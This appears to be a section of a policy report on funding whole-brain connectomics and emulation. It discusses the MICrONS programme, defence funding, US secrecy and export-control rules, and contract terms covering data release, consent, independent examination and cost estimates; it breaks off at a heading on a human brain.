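In 2016 IARPA committed $100 million to three teams. David Cox led one at Harvard. Tai Sing Lee of Carnegie Mellon led another with the geneticist George Church, and planned to label every neuron with a DNA barcode, which nobody had yet done. Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine led the third, with the Allen Institute and Princeton. IARPA's *MICrONS* names only the institutions in Tolias's team as the programme's main contractors, which suggests the other two teams didn't stay until the end. The Allen Institute alone received a contract worth $18.7 million.

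*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the map was made from a single mouse. Researchers at Baylor recorded about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched film clips and artificial patterns. They then shipped the mouse to the Allen Institute, where staff worked around the clock for 12 days to cut the brain tissue into nearly 28,000 slices. Five automated electron microscopes took six months to photograph the slices. Princeton's software traced more than 200,000 cells and found about half a billion synapses. People have proofread the tracings of only some of the neurons.

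Bae and colleagues also report that the knife once bumped and nicked the block of tissue, and that they lost several slices in a row because of damaged films. As a result, they left part of the volume untraced. Anyone who uses the map can take these gaps into account.

The MICrONS consortium put its data online in 2021 and published ten papers in April 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* (2025). The NIH paid part of the project's cost. Other scientists used MICrONS tools to reconstruct the fragment of human brain published in 2024, and the NIH is now paying for work towards a whole mouse brain. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that stored data for MICrONS, has adapted its system for NIH projects.

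IARPA got much less of what it originally wanted. Vogelstein's call aimed for software with nearly human skill. By IARPA's account, the programme ended with algorithms that handled noisy images better, and one had beaten the state of the art in 2019. IARPA's summary doesn't identify that algorithm or the test, so outsiders can't judge the claim or tell whether any intelligence service uses the software. The mathematician David Mumford had praised the mapping in 2016 but doubted that the results would transfer to artificial neural networks.

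People who worry about brain research speeding up AI might object to MICrONS even though it was open. It aimed to find the cortex's learning rules and build them into machines, and the case for delay is strongest for those results. In practice the danger was smaller. The original plan was to record rodents as they learned, but the published recordings cover one mouse watching videos over about a week. They show much more about how its neurons responded than about how its connections changed.

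### What the companies earned

The former MICrONS manager who proposed a private institute with its own incubator also defended the programme's commercial record in The Transmitter. The manager wrote that its researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million and produced $350 million in exits (sales of companies or their shares), and that this dwarfed the government's investment.

These figures come from someone who ran the programme and wanted support for a similar institute, and the article doesn't name the companies. Founders and investors normally keep the proceeds of an exit, so the $350 million isn't a return on the government's $100 million. The figures do suggest that public data doesn't have to stop researchers from starting businesses, though they don't show how much those businesses kept confidential.

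### DARPA and the objection to defence money

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the model for IARPA, was the largest initial backer of the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2013 to develop new tools for studying the brain. DARPA pledged $50 million of the first $110 million, the NIH $40 million and the National Science Foundation $20 million. These figures are opening pledges, not the agencies' current shares of the cost.

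The Scientific American opinion post *Why You Should Care about Pentagon Funding of Obama's BRAIN Initiative* objected to this arrangement. About ten years earlier, a DARPA manager had told its author that the agency was interested in improving soldiers' performance, perhaps with an interface that would let them fly a jet by thought. By the time of the BRAIN Initiative, officials mostly talked about treating injured soldiers. The author thought the Pentagon had become less open about its motives, while neuroscientists pursued its money more eagerly and journalists asked fewer questions.

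MICrONS gives some evidence that defence money shapes research. IARPA funded research on visual cortex because it wanted better pattern recognition. A medical charity might have chosen a region damaged by disease, and Byrnes would have preferred the hypothalamus. But every funder chooses topics, and IARPA's choice produced data that medical researchers can also use.

It is harder to show that the money makes scientists less critical. The post relies on its author's impressions and doesn't compare scientists who took defence money with those who didn't. A scientist who hopes for another grant does have a reason to keep quiet about the agency's plans, but university scientists have the same reason not to annoy a private donor. Unlike a private donor, a defence agency may plan uses that it can't legally discuss, so even a scientist willing to object may not know what to object to.

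Defenders of these agencies reply that they fund work others refuse. The former MICrONS manager argued that the NIH is excellent at supporting medical research but isn't designed for large, sustained and risky projects. In 1979 Francis Crick gave a complete wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. IARPA later paid researchers to attempt much of this. After they showed that the methods could work, the NIH took on the larger job of mapping a whole mouse brain.

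The reply is more convincing about risk than about patience. IARPA's MICrONS programme ran for five years, whereas the private Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported fly mapping at Janelia for two decades. An open funder without a defence budget could copy IARPA's method by paying several teams to try different approaches and testing them at fixed intervals.

### How research becomes secret in the United States

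American policy starts from openness. The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189, addresses federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The term excludes proprietary research and product development.

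The directive leaves fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work. It should decide this before awarding a grant and review its grants periodically afterwards. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned almost immediately that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole. The directive's final sentence does allow other restrictions set by statute, including export controls.

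Directive 189 still applies, according to Mondaq's 2026 legal analysis *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*. The Defense Department had also told its agencies to follow the directive, in a memorandum that the Association of American Universities circulated as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. So an agency couldn't normally classify what a university discovered with a private donor's money. Presidents can replace such orders without asking Congress, so a project's lawyers should check which version is in force.

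Patent law reaches further, because it applies to private inventions too. Under a 1951 law, if a defence agency believes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret. The order normally lasts a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and go to prison. The order applies to patent applications, so the patent office can't use it to restrict a team that publishes a method without trying to patent it.

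Export controls cover technology as well as goods. A laboratory can "export" a method by explaining it to a foreign student in Boston. Fundamental research is exempt from these rules if the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for security or commercial reasons.

A private funder could accidentally remove this protection by reserving the right to veto publication. The work may then no longer count as fundamental research, even if the funder only wants to prevent misuse. A brief check for patentable inventions before publication normally doesn't have this effect. If the work loses that status, the university might need a licence before teaching the method to a foreign student, depending on the technology, the student's nationality and the intended use. Many neuroscience methods probably wouldn't need a licence, but the university would have to check, and a laboratory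 with students from many countries might prefer to refuse the grant.

Export controls can apply even to equipment that scientists use for open research. In August 2026 Plexon, a small Texas company, agreed to a $1.7 million penalty for selling brain-recording systems to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The US government had restricted exports to the academy because it suspected work on "brain-control weaponry", according to Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine*. MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) put the number of systems at eight. Plexon sold them through a distributor and may not have known who the customer was, but sellers can be liable under these rules even if they don't know. Plexon won't have to pay the penalty if it completes an audit and commits no more violations for five years.

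Such electrode systems are ordinary tools for an emulation project. Export law wouldn't stop the same academy from downloading the MICrONS recordings, because it doesn't cover published data.

Stricter US export rules for brain-computer interfaces have been pending for years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for views in its *Request for Comments Concerning the Imposition of Export Controls* (2021). Companies and universities replied that broad controls would slow research, and some opposed any controls at all, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Could Harm Innovation, Use of Brain-Computer Tech, BIS Hears* (2022). The rules were still a proposal when Plexon settled. Lawyers disagree about what the rules would cover. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 million penalty for export violations* (2026) treats Plexon's systems as brain-computer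 interfaces, while Export Law Blog argues that they aren't, because the government's definition requires information to flow both ways.

An emulation project could cross each line at a different point.

| Rule | What it covers | When an emulation project could cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 189 | Federally funded research that scientists ordinarily publish | It stops mapping brains for publication and starts building emulations for a customer |
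| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | An agency decides that a learning rule it paid for would improve a weapon or a spying system |
| Patent secrecy | Patent applications, including private ones | A company tries to patent a scanner that makes human emulation practical |
| Export controls | Equipment, and technology that researchers don't intend to publish | The team ships electrodes to a restricted buyer, or teaches a confidential method to a foreign colleague |

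### Open results with fewer partners

American officials are putting more pressure on scientists' partnerships than on their publications. The Defense Department keeps a list of 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran that it considers a security concern. Congress has barred the department from paying universities for fundamental research done with these institutions, though an official can waive the ban, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). In July 2026 the department added prominent civilian universities to the list.

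The following month it gave 30 American universities two weeks to review their foreign ties or risk losing future federal research money (Military Times, *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions*, 2026). The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The universities took more than 80 steps to end relationships, according to an official statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer (*Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, 2026). Some of those relationships were with organisations that weren't on the list, so universities gave up more than the law required.

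The department had already announced automated vetting and more spot checks in January (Edwards, 2026, *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*). A bill that members of Congress introduced in September 2025 would extend the ban on collaboration to all federal funding and to any Chinese university that does research for national defence. If the bill passed, an NIH-funded brain map could lose the same partners as a Pentagon-funded one.

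A defence-funded emulation project could publish every result and still be unable to work with a leading Chinese laboratory. The laboratory could use the published data, but the two teams couldn't plan experiments together or check each other's unpublished work. MICrONS began under looser conditions. Its funding call was open to foreign applicants, and its main paper has contributors based in Germany, Greece and Switzerland.

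### What is known about other countries

China's government launched a national programme in brain science and brain-inspired computing in 2021. The best-known Chinese result close to emulation is the Fudan model, which lacks measured wiring. Japan's Brain/MINDS project has studied the marmoset, a small monkey, since 2014 and shares data online. Europe's Human Brain Project was a civilian programme.

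None of this is evidence of a military emulation project. The United States imposed its restrictions on the Academy of Military Medical Sciences over suspicions about weapons that affect the brain, which are a different technology from emulation. An army could use brain recordings to develop prosthetic limbs, drugs or better interfaces for pilots without any interest in copying a mind.

Nobody outside the governments concerned can say whether a state is secretly funding brain emulation. The US agency IARPA once published a list of its work, *Neuroscience Programs at IARPA*, which included MICrONS and two projects on how people make sense of information and store concepts, but a public list can't rule out classified projects. Outsiders would lack public evidence whether or not such projects existed, so the absence of evidence shouldn't persuade a funder that a race has begun.

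An agency can easily justify secrecy by citing an imagined rival. If it says that another country is ahead, a funder should ask for evidence that independent experts can examine, in confidence if necessary.

### Military uses of emulation

No army can use a human emulation yet, so claims about military uses are based on argument rather than observation. The most plausible near-term uses come from partial results that don't require an emulated brain. IARPA wanted image recognition, and American export officials have said that brain-computer interfaces could improve soldiers' abilities or help them control unmanned vehicles.

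In the Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026), Shravishtha Ajaykumar expects emulated minds in government and military systems to make decisions faster than people can, which would leave less time to stop a crisis from escalating. Responsibility would also become harder to assign. If copies of the same officer ran in several command centres and one ordered an attack, investigators would have to establish which copy gave the order and whether anybody had altered it.

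The argument about speed is weaker for early emulations, which would probably cost far more than ordinary AI that reacts just as fast. An army might still want emulations for their judgement or loyalty, and Shulman's police force of copied loyalists would need both. (Ajaykumar also accepts Eon's account of its uploaded fly with little scepticism, which may make human emulation seem closer than it is.)

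Ajaykumar compares brain data to encrypted messages that spies collect now in the hope of decoding them later. An intelligence agency could keep a dead person's preserved brain for the same reason. If scientists learned to read memories from its structure, the agency could search it for names and passwords. If they learned to emulate the brain, interrogators could question a copy, restore it to its earlier state and try again. The person would not have consented to either use. A method that worked on stored brains that weren't prepared before death would make this easier, so an open funder should consider the risk before publishing one.

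Recruitment would also raise problems, because soldiers must follow orders and may not feel free to refuse when asked to volunteer for scanning. The rule against emulating a project's own staff applies at least as strongly to soldiers, whose employer can imprison them for disobedience.

Ajaykumar proposes that India's cybersecurity agency, its biotechnology department and its defence research organisation should coordinate oversight of these technologies. Defence researchers would know the military dangers, but they might also want the military uses. They could advise an oversight body without having a vote on it.

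### Whether an agency should lead

The best argument for putting military and intelligence agencies in the lead is that they can protect things nobody should publish. They have guarded buildings, isolated computers and vetted staff, and they can have people prosecuted for leaks. A runnable human emulation would need that sort of protection. Few universities could provide it, and the cost might bankrupt a startup.

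Even so, agencies lose secrets. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The WannaCry attackers then used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An agency's emulation would also attract the most capable thieves, because rival governments would assume it was valuable.

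Agencies also answer to a government, and in a democracy to a legislature that can cut their budgets. Legislators on the right committees can question officials about classified work, whereas nobody can compel a private donor to explain a gift. But those legislators aren't neuroscientists. If one in ten of the field's roughly 500 specialists had a security clearance, only 50 could review a classified emulation, and the project would probably already employ many of them.

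For MICrONS, IARPA appointed two outside organisations, Sandia National Laboratories and Johns Hopkins APL, to test and evaluate the teams' work. This is better than letting a company evaluate its own emulation, but it is only a partial solution, because the agency still chooses the testers and decides what the public hears about their results.

Private funders without a security clearance also couldn't read the results of classified work they had paid for, so they would have no way of knowing whether to stop funding it.

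Rivals' suspicion may be the most serious drawback. An army's success would frighten other countries more than a university's, and in the race model the added enmity could outweigh the safety gained from a longer lead. Foreign governments might distrust even an agency that published everything, because they couldn't be sure it was withholding nothing.

These drawbacks are fairly small while a project is making maps and tools. In MICrONS, for example, an intelligence agency paid for such work, and universities and institutes did it and published the results. Open funders can reasonably help fund a project like that if the grants are unclassified and the data become public on a fixed schedule. They have less reason to fund one whose main product is a learning rule for military AI, even if its brain maps are open.

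The people guarding a running human emulation could also use it. A government could split the job, with a security agency protecting the building and the computers while a civilian body decides who may run copies and for what purpose. Both would still belong to the same government, so other countries would have little reason to trust the arrangement unless their own inspectors could count the copies.

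## Writing and checking the terms of funding

A funder has the most influence before signing. Afterwards the team has the money and the data, and the funder can enforce only what both sides agreed in writing. The agreement therefore needs to specify how the funder can tell, without relying on the team's word, that each promise has been broken.

### Release dates and embargoes

The strictest well-known release rule comes from genetics. In 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed in Bermuda to put longer stretches of DNA sequence online within 24 hours. An NIH policy that took effect in 2023 gives grantees more time. They should share data when they publish a paper about it or when the grant ends, whichever comes first.

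A deadline for releasing data works badly if it depends on the map being finished, because people can go on correcting a map for years. Most neurons in MICrONS still needed proofreading when its main papers came out, four years after the data was released. If the contract had let the team wait for a complete map, outsiders might still have no data. It is safer to count from the date the microscopes finish imaging a block of tissue, because their logs record it.

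Marblestone and Payne propose yearly releases for a $150 million project to map five small mammals. The team would publish a pilot volume of about ten cubic millimetres in the first year and a complete male mouse by the end of the second. A funder who saw no pilot volume after twelve months would know early that something was wrong.

A team can meet every deadline and still release files that nobody can use. Outsiders need metadata that tells them the size of each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), how far the tissue was expanded, what each colour shows, which slices are missing and what the animal had experienced. Preparing this information can take a lot of work. After most of FlyWire's proofreading was done, researchers in Cambridge wrote more than 800,000 annotations to help others find their way around the map, according to Cambridge Network's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is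 most complex brain ever mapped*. A contract should pay for this work separately, or the team will leave it until the money has gone.

If every paper using the data comes from a laboratory that knows the team, the metadata may be poor. The funder can check directly by paying an outside laboratory to trace ten neurons from the public files without contacting anyone on the project. The 2025 brain emulation survey is a good small-scale model. Zanichelli and colleagues published its datasets and the code for its cost calculator, and documented the units and inputs of every formula. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the survey, lists a reporting checklist for neuroscience papers among projects that would cost about $100,000.

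### Licences, credit and patents

The survey's materials carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, if they credit the source. That licence is a good default for maps and recordings. Creative Commons advises against using its licences for software, so code needs a separate open-source licence.

Extra licence conditions can do more damage than a funder expects, because they can stop people from publishing work that combines datasets. FlyWire's data are free for non-commercial use, while E11 Bio requires people who adapt its images to share the result on terms that permit commercial use. Anyone who merged adapted material from both would break one of the licences by publishing it. If outsiders keep writing to ask whether they may use the data, the licence is too restrictive or too confusing.

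FlyWire is also a model for sharing credit. One of its main papers, cited in MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped*, lists the FlyWire Consortium as an author alongside the named scientists. A group name can hide who did what, so the project should also publish what each person contributed. A team leader may instead claim too much credit, by expecting to be an author on every paper that uses the data. A funder can spot this by checking whether the leader's name keeps appearing on other laboratories' papers.

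Patents need their own clause because Creative Commons licences don't cover them. Since 1980, American law has let a government agency that funded an invention require the owner to license it to others if the owner doesn't make it available on reasonable terms. But no agency had done this by the end of 2024, although several groups had asked. A private funder would do better to get the licence at the start. The team could keep its patents and sell microscopes, while the contract gave every non-profit laboratory a free licence to use the method for research. The funder should ask for a list of patent applications each year, and worry if a partner that isn't bound by the contract has filed any of them.

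### Human data, consent and withdrawal

The NIH's database of genetic studies, dbGaP, shows how controlled access can work. Researchers apply with a stated purpose, a committee decides whether to approve the request, and their institution promises that they won't try to identify anyone. In 2008 the NIH had to remove summary statistics it had published openly, because scientists had shown they could tell from the totals whether a particular person was in a study. A model trained on brain scans might also reveal something about the volunteers, so the access rules should cover models as well as recordings.

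An access committee can also fail by approving every application or by taking so long that researchers give up. Publishing the number of applications, the number refused and the typical waiting time would expose both problems.

UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, lets them choose how far to withdraw. They can ask it to stop contacting them, to stop collecting new information from their medical records, or to stop using their data altogether. Even the last option can't undo completed research. A brain emulation project would have the same difficulty. Schons wrote in Asimov Press that he expects the first human models to combine data from many people. Once a donor's recordings have helped to set a model's parameters, the team would have to retrain the model without them to remove that person's contribution.

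The consent form should therefore give a date after which withdrawal no longer affects existing models, and the team should record whose data went into each model version. Without this record, the right to withdraw gives volunteers little protection, because the team can't tell which versions used their data.

After a donor dies, someone else can represent them while the team maps their brain. In 2013 researchers published the genome of HeLa, a line of cells taken from Henrietta Lacks without her consent in 1951. After her family objected, the NIH moved the data to controlled access and gave two relatives seats on the group that reviews requests to use it. Brain donors could name a representative in advance, with the right to refuse uses that the consent form didn't cover. This arrangement fails if the representative works for the project, or dies and isn't replaced.

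### Naming the funders

Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research, publishes its grants in a form anyone can search. 360Giving's *A high-quality connectome of the complete adult Drosophila central nervous system* records an award of about £4.1 million for mapping the fly's central nervous system, with the applicant's surname and the committee responsible. It also explains how grantees can request a correction. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* lists Wellcome among several funders of the male fly map, so readers can connect the map to Wellcome's funding.

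Such records let outsiders notice interests that would otherwise be hard to see. The neuroscientist Gregory Jefferis led a 2023 report for Wellcome on how to map a mouse brain. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* lists him as one of three holders of a 2024 award to extend the work to mice. Readers of the report can now see that he later received money for the kind of work it recommended. There's nothing improper about this, since few people know enough to write such a report or do the work.

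Disclosure often fails through carelessness. The cover of the 2025 survey lists one funder, the Fieldcrest Foundation. The project's web page instead lists Fieldcrest Ventures, the Foresight Institute and MxSchons GmbH, the company of Max Schons, who led the project. The difference matters little in a technical survey, but conflicting public lists are a warning sign that is easy to check for. The contract should require a single list of funders, with amounts, that the team updates whenever it accepts new money.

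### Security without a general gag

Since January 2025, the NIH has required people who use its controlled genetic data to attest that their computers meet a US government standard for protecting sensitive information. The attestation doesn't prove that anyone set up the computers properly. A team that can't quickly show who opened a protected file last month probably isn't protecting that file.

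Security clauses can also cover too much. One that applies to "all project data" would let a team withhold an ordinary map of a fly's brain. The contract should list each protected file, why it is protected and when the protection ends. A university's lawyers also need to check any right to stop publication, because it could end the project's exemption from export controls.

### Examining confidential work

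The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regularly examines research that the public can't see. Drug companies give it data on individual patients, and its own statisticians repeat the analysis. The FDA can't legally reveal trade secrets, but it can refuse to approve the drug. An examiner of a confidential brain map needs similar access to the underlying data, and the findings must have consequences for the company.

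The company would first deposit its images and finished tracing with an independent custodian. It would also publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them. The examiner would then choose places in the brain at random. People who hadn't seen the company's tracing would trace the neurons there, and the examiner would compare the two versions. The examiner should sample places in the tissue rather than neurons from the company's list, because the list leaves out every neuron that the software missed.

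If a share *q* of the neurons contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of neurons were seriously wrong, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them. A clean sample of that size would therefore give the examiner good reason to think that fewer than one neuron in a hundred is seriously wrong. In a mouse, that could still be nearly 700,000 neurons.

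Zanichelli and colleagues report that correcting one of the harder mouse neurons takes about 40 hours. They put the direct cost at $400 if proofreaders earn $10 an hour, or up to $1,000 if a customer hires a tracing service. At those rates, checking 300 neurons would cost $120,000 to $300,000, a small part of a $100 million budget.

The bigger problem is what the examiner may tell the public. For decades the FDA published its reviews of approved drugs but kept most rejection letters confidential, and it began releasing those letters in bulk only in 2025. A funder should insist that the examiner publish the error rate, the share of the brain that is missing and any access the company refused. The company could have 30 days to remove trade secrets, but it should not be able to remove findings. The funder should choose and pay the examiner, and hold back part of the grant until the report appears.

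If a company announces its result before the examiner has finished, it has probably stopped taking the examination seriously. To check a running model, the examiner would need recordings that the company has never seen, as the dispute over Eon's fly showed.

### When to review the terms

Embryo research has a review trigger that is easy to understand. In 1984 a British committee recommended that scientists stop growing human embryos in the laboratory after 14 days, and Parliament made this law in 1990. The limit was easy to respect while nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams came within about a day of it, and in 2021 the main international society of stem cell scientists dropped its absolute ban on going further. Other researchers have used stem cells to make embryo-like structures that fall outside the original definition.

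If an emulation project's contract calls for a review when the team runs a "whole" mammal brain, the team could avoid the review by stopping at 89 per cent of the neurons. It would be better for the contract to name several events that an outsider can date, such as the first recording of learning in tissue that the team plans to map, the first mammal model that runs for a minute, and a tenfold fall in the cost of scanning. Any one of these would trigger a review by people with no financial interest in the project.

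The review should be able to relax the terms as well as tighten them. For example, if another group publishes a method that the project has withheld, the project may no longer have a reason to withhold it. A proposal to move a trigger just before the team reaches it is a clear warning sign, though it may sometimes be justified.

### What a mouse map would cost

Suppose a funder has $100 million and wants a map of a whole mouse brain in five years. A few years ago, that budget would have been far too small. According to Schons, the 2023 Wellcome report estimated imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at $7–21 billion. The work would take up to 17 years and produce about 500 petabytes of images. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a summary of the report, attributes the larger figure to about 100,000 person-years of proofreading.

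That is less than three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. Zanichelli and colleagues report 40 hours, but for some of the hardest neurons to trace, and many others are much smaller. Still, the gap between the two figures shows how much the estimate depends on the time needed to trace an average neuron, which nobody has measured across a whole mouse brain.

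Schons now thinks roughly $100 million would be enough because of three advances: expansion microscopy, which lets cheaper light microscopes replace electron microscopes; E11 Bio's barcodes; and PATHFINDER, a Google Research program that corrects most tracing errors without human help. E11's leader, Payne (2024), had similarly predicted in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* that E11's method would cut the total cost at least a hundredfold.

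The table combines these claims. Its last column simply divides the old estimate by the claimed saving, and nobody has tested the result.

| Stage | 2023 estimate | Claimed saving | Cost if the claims hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 10 times, from light microscopes | $20–30 million |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons | $800 million | 10 to 100 times, from more efficient software | $8–80 million |
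| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 84 times from PATHFINDER, and another 8 times if barcodes add to it | $10–31 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $38–141 million |

A budget of $100 million is plausible if everything works together. If barcodes added nothing to PATHFINDER, proofreading alone would cost $83–250 million. If the team had to use electron microscopes, imaging alone would cost more than the whole budget.

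There are good reasons to doubt that the savings can simply be multiplied together. PATHFINDER achieved its 84-fold gain on high-quality electron microscope images, whereas the barcodes need light microscopes. E11's eightfold improvement is in how far the software follows a neuron before making a mistake, and human labour may not fall by the same factor. Barcoding also requires a virus to reach nearly every neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one promising virus injected into the blood reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells, and barcoding a whole brain "is not currently possible".

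Imaging could also cost more than the table suggests. E11 needs several rounds of staining to read its barcodes. If it took six rounds, each costing as much as a single scan, the $20–30 million would become $120–180 million. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) points out that expanded tissue can also tear or stretch unevenly. Light microscopes need to become faster too. In one recent demonstration, a standard microscope took six and a half hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of expanded brain. At that speed, imaging a whole mouse brain would take about 370 years.

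E11's timetable was also demanding. Payne planned to increase the volume roughly tenfold each year. The sample that E11 published in 2025 was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, so it would take nearly five such increases to reach the 500 cubic millimetres of a mouse brain. E11 would reach that volume in 2030 if it achieved the planned increase every year.

Optimists disagree about the price. Later in the same essay, Schons puts a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", even if software does almost all the proofreading. Marblestone and Payne think a map could soon cost nearer to $30 million, with each further brain costing less because a team can reuse its equipment. A funder should therefore treat $100 million as a target and release the money in stages. Mapping a 500-cubic-millimetre brain for that amount would mean an average cost of $200,000 per cubic millimetre.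 The team could spend the first $10 million or so on equipment and a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres, then show what each additional cubic millimetre would cost.

### Storing the images

The number of bytes in a brain scan is

*V* × *b* × *c* / (*a*³ × *k*),

where *V* is the brain's volume, *a* is the width of a voxel, *b* is the number of bytes for each voxel, *c* is the number of colours and *k* is how much software compresses the files. A mouse brain at 10 nanometres with one byte, one colour and no compression comes to 500 petabytes. Collins and colleagues assume 18 nanometres, which they think is fine enough to trace neurons, and get 85.7 petabytes.

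Newer imaging can raise or lower the total amount of data. Wider voxels reduce it, but each extra colour adds a complete set of images. With 18-nanometre voxels, 20 colours would need 1,714 petabytes, more than three times the 2023 estimate.

Compression makes a bigger difference. Collins and colleagues cite software that shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without making neurons much harder to trace. *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program trained to find synapses was right 93.9 per cent of the time on human brain images compressed 512-fold, compared with 94.1 per cent on the originals. The study tested tracing only within single images, so it's too early to assume that software could follow a neuron through thousands of compressed slices.

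| What the project keeps | Petabytes | Yearly cost at $1 per terabyte a month | Yearly cost at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-nanometre images, one colour | 500 | $6 million | $120 million |
| The same images, compressed 128-fold | 3.9 | $47,000 | $940,000 |
| 18-nanometre images, one colour | 85.7 | $1 million | $21 million |
| 18-nanometre images, 20 colours | 1,714 | $21 million | $411 million |

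The two prices are round numbers, but they are close to what Amazon has charged for years. Its American list price for large amounts of data is about $21 per terabyte a month if users can open the files immediately, and $0.99 in its cheapest archive. At those rates, 500 petabytes would cost about $126 million a year with immediate access, or $5.9 million in the archive. Large customers can negotiate, so the funder should get a written quote before signing.

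The cheap archive isn't really open, because a user may have to wait many hours for a file. Downloading all 500 petabytes once would also cost $25 million at five cents per gigabyte, a typical bulk rate. The project could buy its own disks instead. At the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues use, disks for a single copy would cost $5.5 million, not including backups, electricity, staff and replacements.

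Payne expects that the raw images of a mouse would cost more than $1 billion to keep in the cloud, so the team would have to process and compress them as they arrive. This makes the map harder to check, because the software that Yang and colleagues built sometimes fills in faint or broken cell membranes. These repairs often help with tracing, but an examiner who sees only the compressed images can't tell a real membrane from one the software drew. Before the team deletes any originals, the examiner should choose random blocks for the team to keep unaltered. Keeping 1 per cent of a 500-petabyte scan would cost about $1.2 million a year at the higher price.

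### Three ways to spend $100 million

Suppose the team maps a fifth of the mouse brain each year. The funder could require the team to release each part immediately or allow a 12-month embargo. It could instead pay a company that keeps the map confidential and accepts an outside examiner.

| | Immediate release | 12-month embargo | Confidential company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders have after five years | The whole map | Four-fifths of it | The examiner's report |
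| Likely cost of duplication | Little | Little, if the team announces the project | $100 million for each rival that starts from scratch |
| Who can find mistakes | Anyone | The team for a year, then anyone | The company and the examiner |
| What happens if the money runs out in year three | The public keeps the finished parts | The public gets them within a year | The data go to whoever buys the company's assets |

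The greatest harm of secrecy is duplicated work. If two companies each spend $100 million to map a mouse brain in secret, each gets one map and the public gets none. If the first company had published its map and methods, the second $100 million could have paid for maps of about three more brains, at Marblestone and Payne's figure of $30 million each. Scientists could then have compared individual mice, which would have taught them much more than repeating the first map in private.

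A second secret project is quite likely, because several groups already want to map a mouse brain. E11 and Eon have plans, and the 2024 Wellcome award supports another effort. The NIH is also paying for pilot work on about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Google Research, which is part of the NIH effort, gives the goal as 10 to 15 cubic millimetres.

Openness costs very little by comparison if the project compresses its images, because keeping 3.9 petabytes online for ten years would cost about $9 million. A confidential company would also have to store its images, but even if it stored nothing, secrecy would save money overall only if the chance of a duplicate were below about 9 per cent.

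A 12-month embargo adds almost nothing to the total cost, because nobody is likely to spend $100 million and five years on a map of their own to avoid the wait. It gives the team time to correct mistakes and publish first, which may help it recruit academics. But it delays everyone else who could use the map, and FlyWire showed that good rules on credit can protect a team while others work with its data. On these figures, immediate release is the best choice and a 12-month embargo is a reasonable second.

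### What would change the choice

Private money matters most. If the funder had only $40 million and investors would supply the other $60 million in return for secrecy, refusing secrecy might mean that no map is made. Marblestone and Payne think companies are unlikely to pay for a fully open connectome, since no single firm could capture most of the benefit. In return for its $40 million, the funder could then require a release date, perhaps three years after the company finishes the map. The custodian would already hold the files and would publish them on that date, or earlier if the company closed.

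Storage would matter more if compression turned out to destroy something modellers need. Keeping 500 petabytes of originals online for immediate use would cost more in one year than making the map, so the funder would have to put the originals in an archive and publish only the traced neurons and compressed images. The release would be less complete, but that wouldn't make a secret project any better.

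Better tracing software would weaken one argument for openness. Proofreading is slow, and outside laboratories can improve an open map for free by correcting the circuits they study and sharing the results. If software did nearly all of this work, a company would need their help less. But those laboratories would still want to use the map, and would have to pay for another if they couldn't.

Evidence that mouse connectomes were dangerous would outweigh any of these drawbacks. If someone showed that a mouse connectome gave AI developers a learning method they couldn't find elsewhere, a 12-month embargo with an independent review would be better than immediate release.

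### Terms for a human brain

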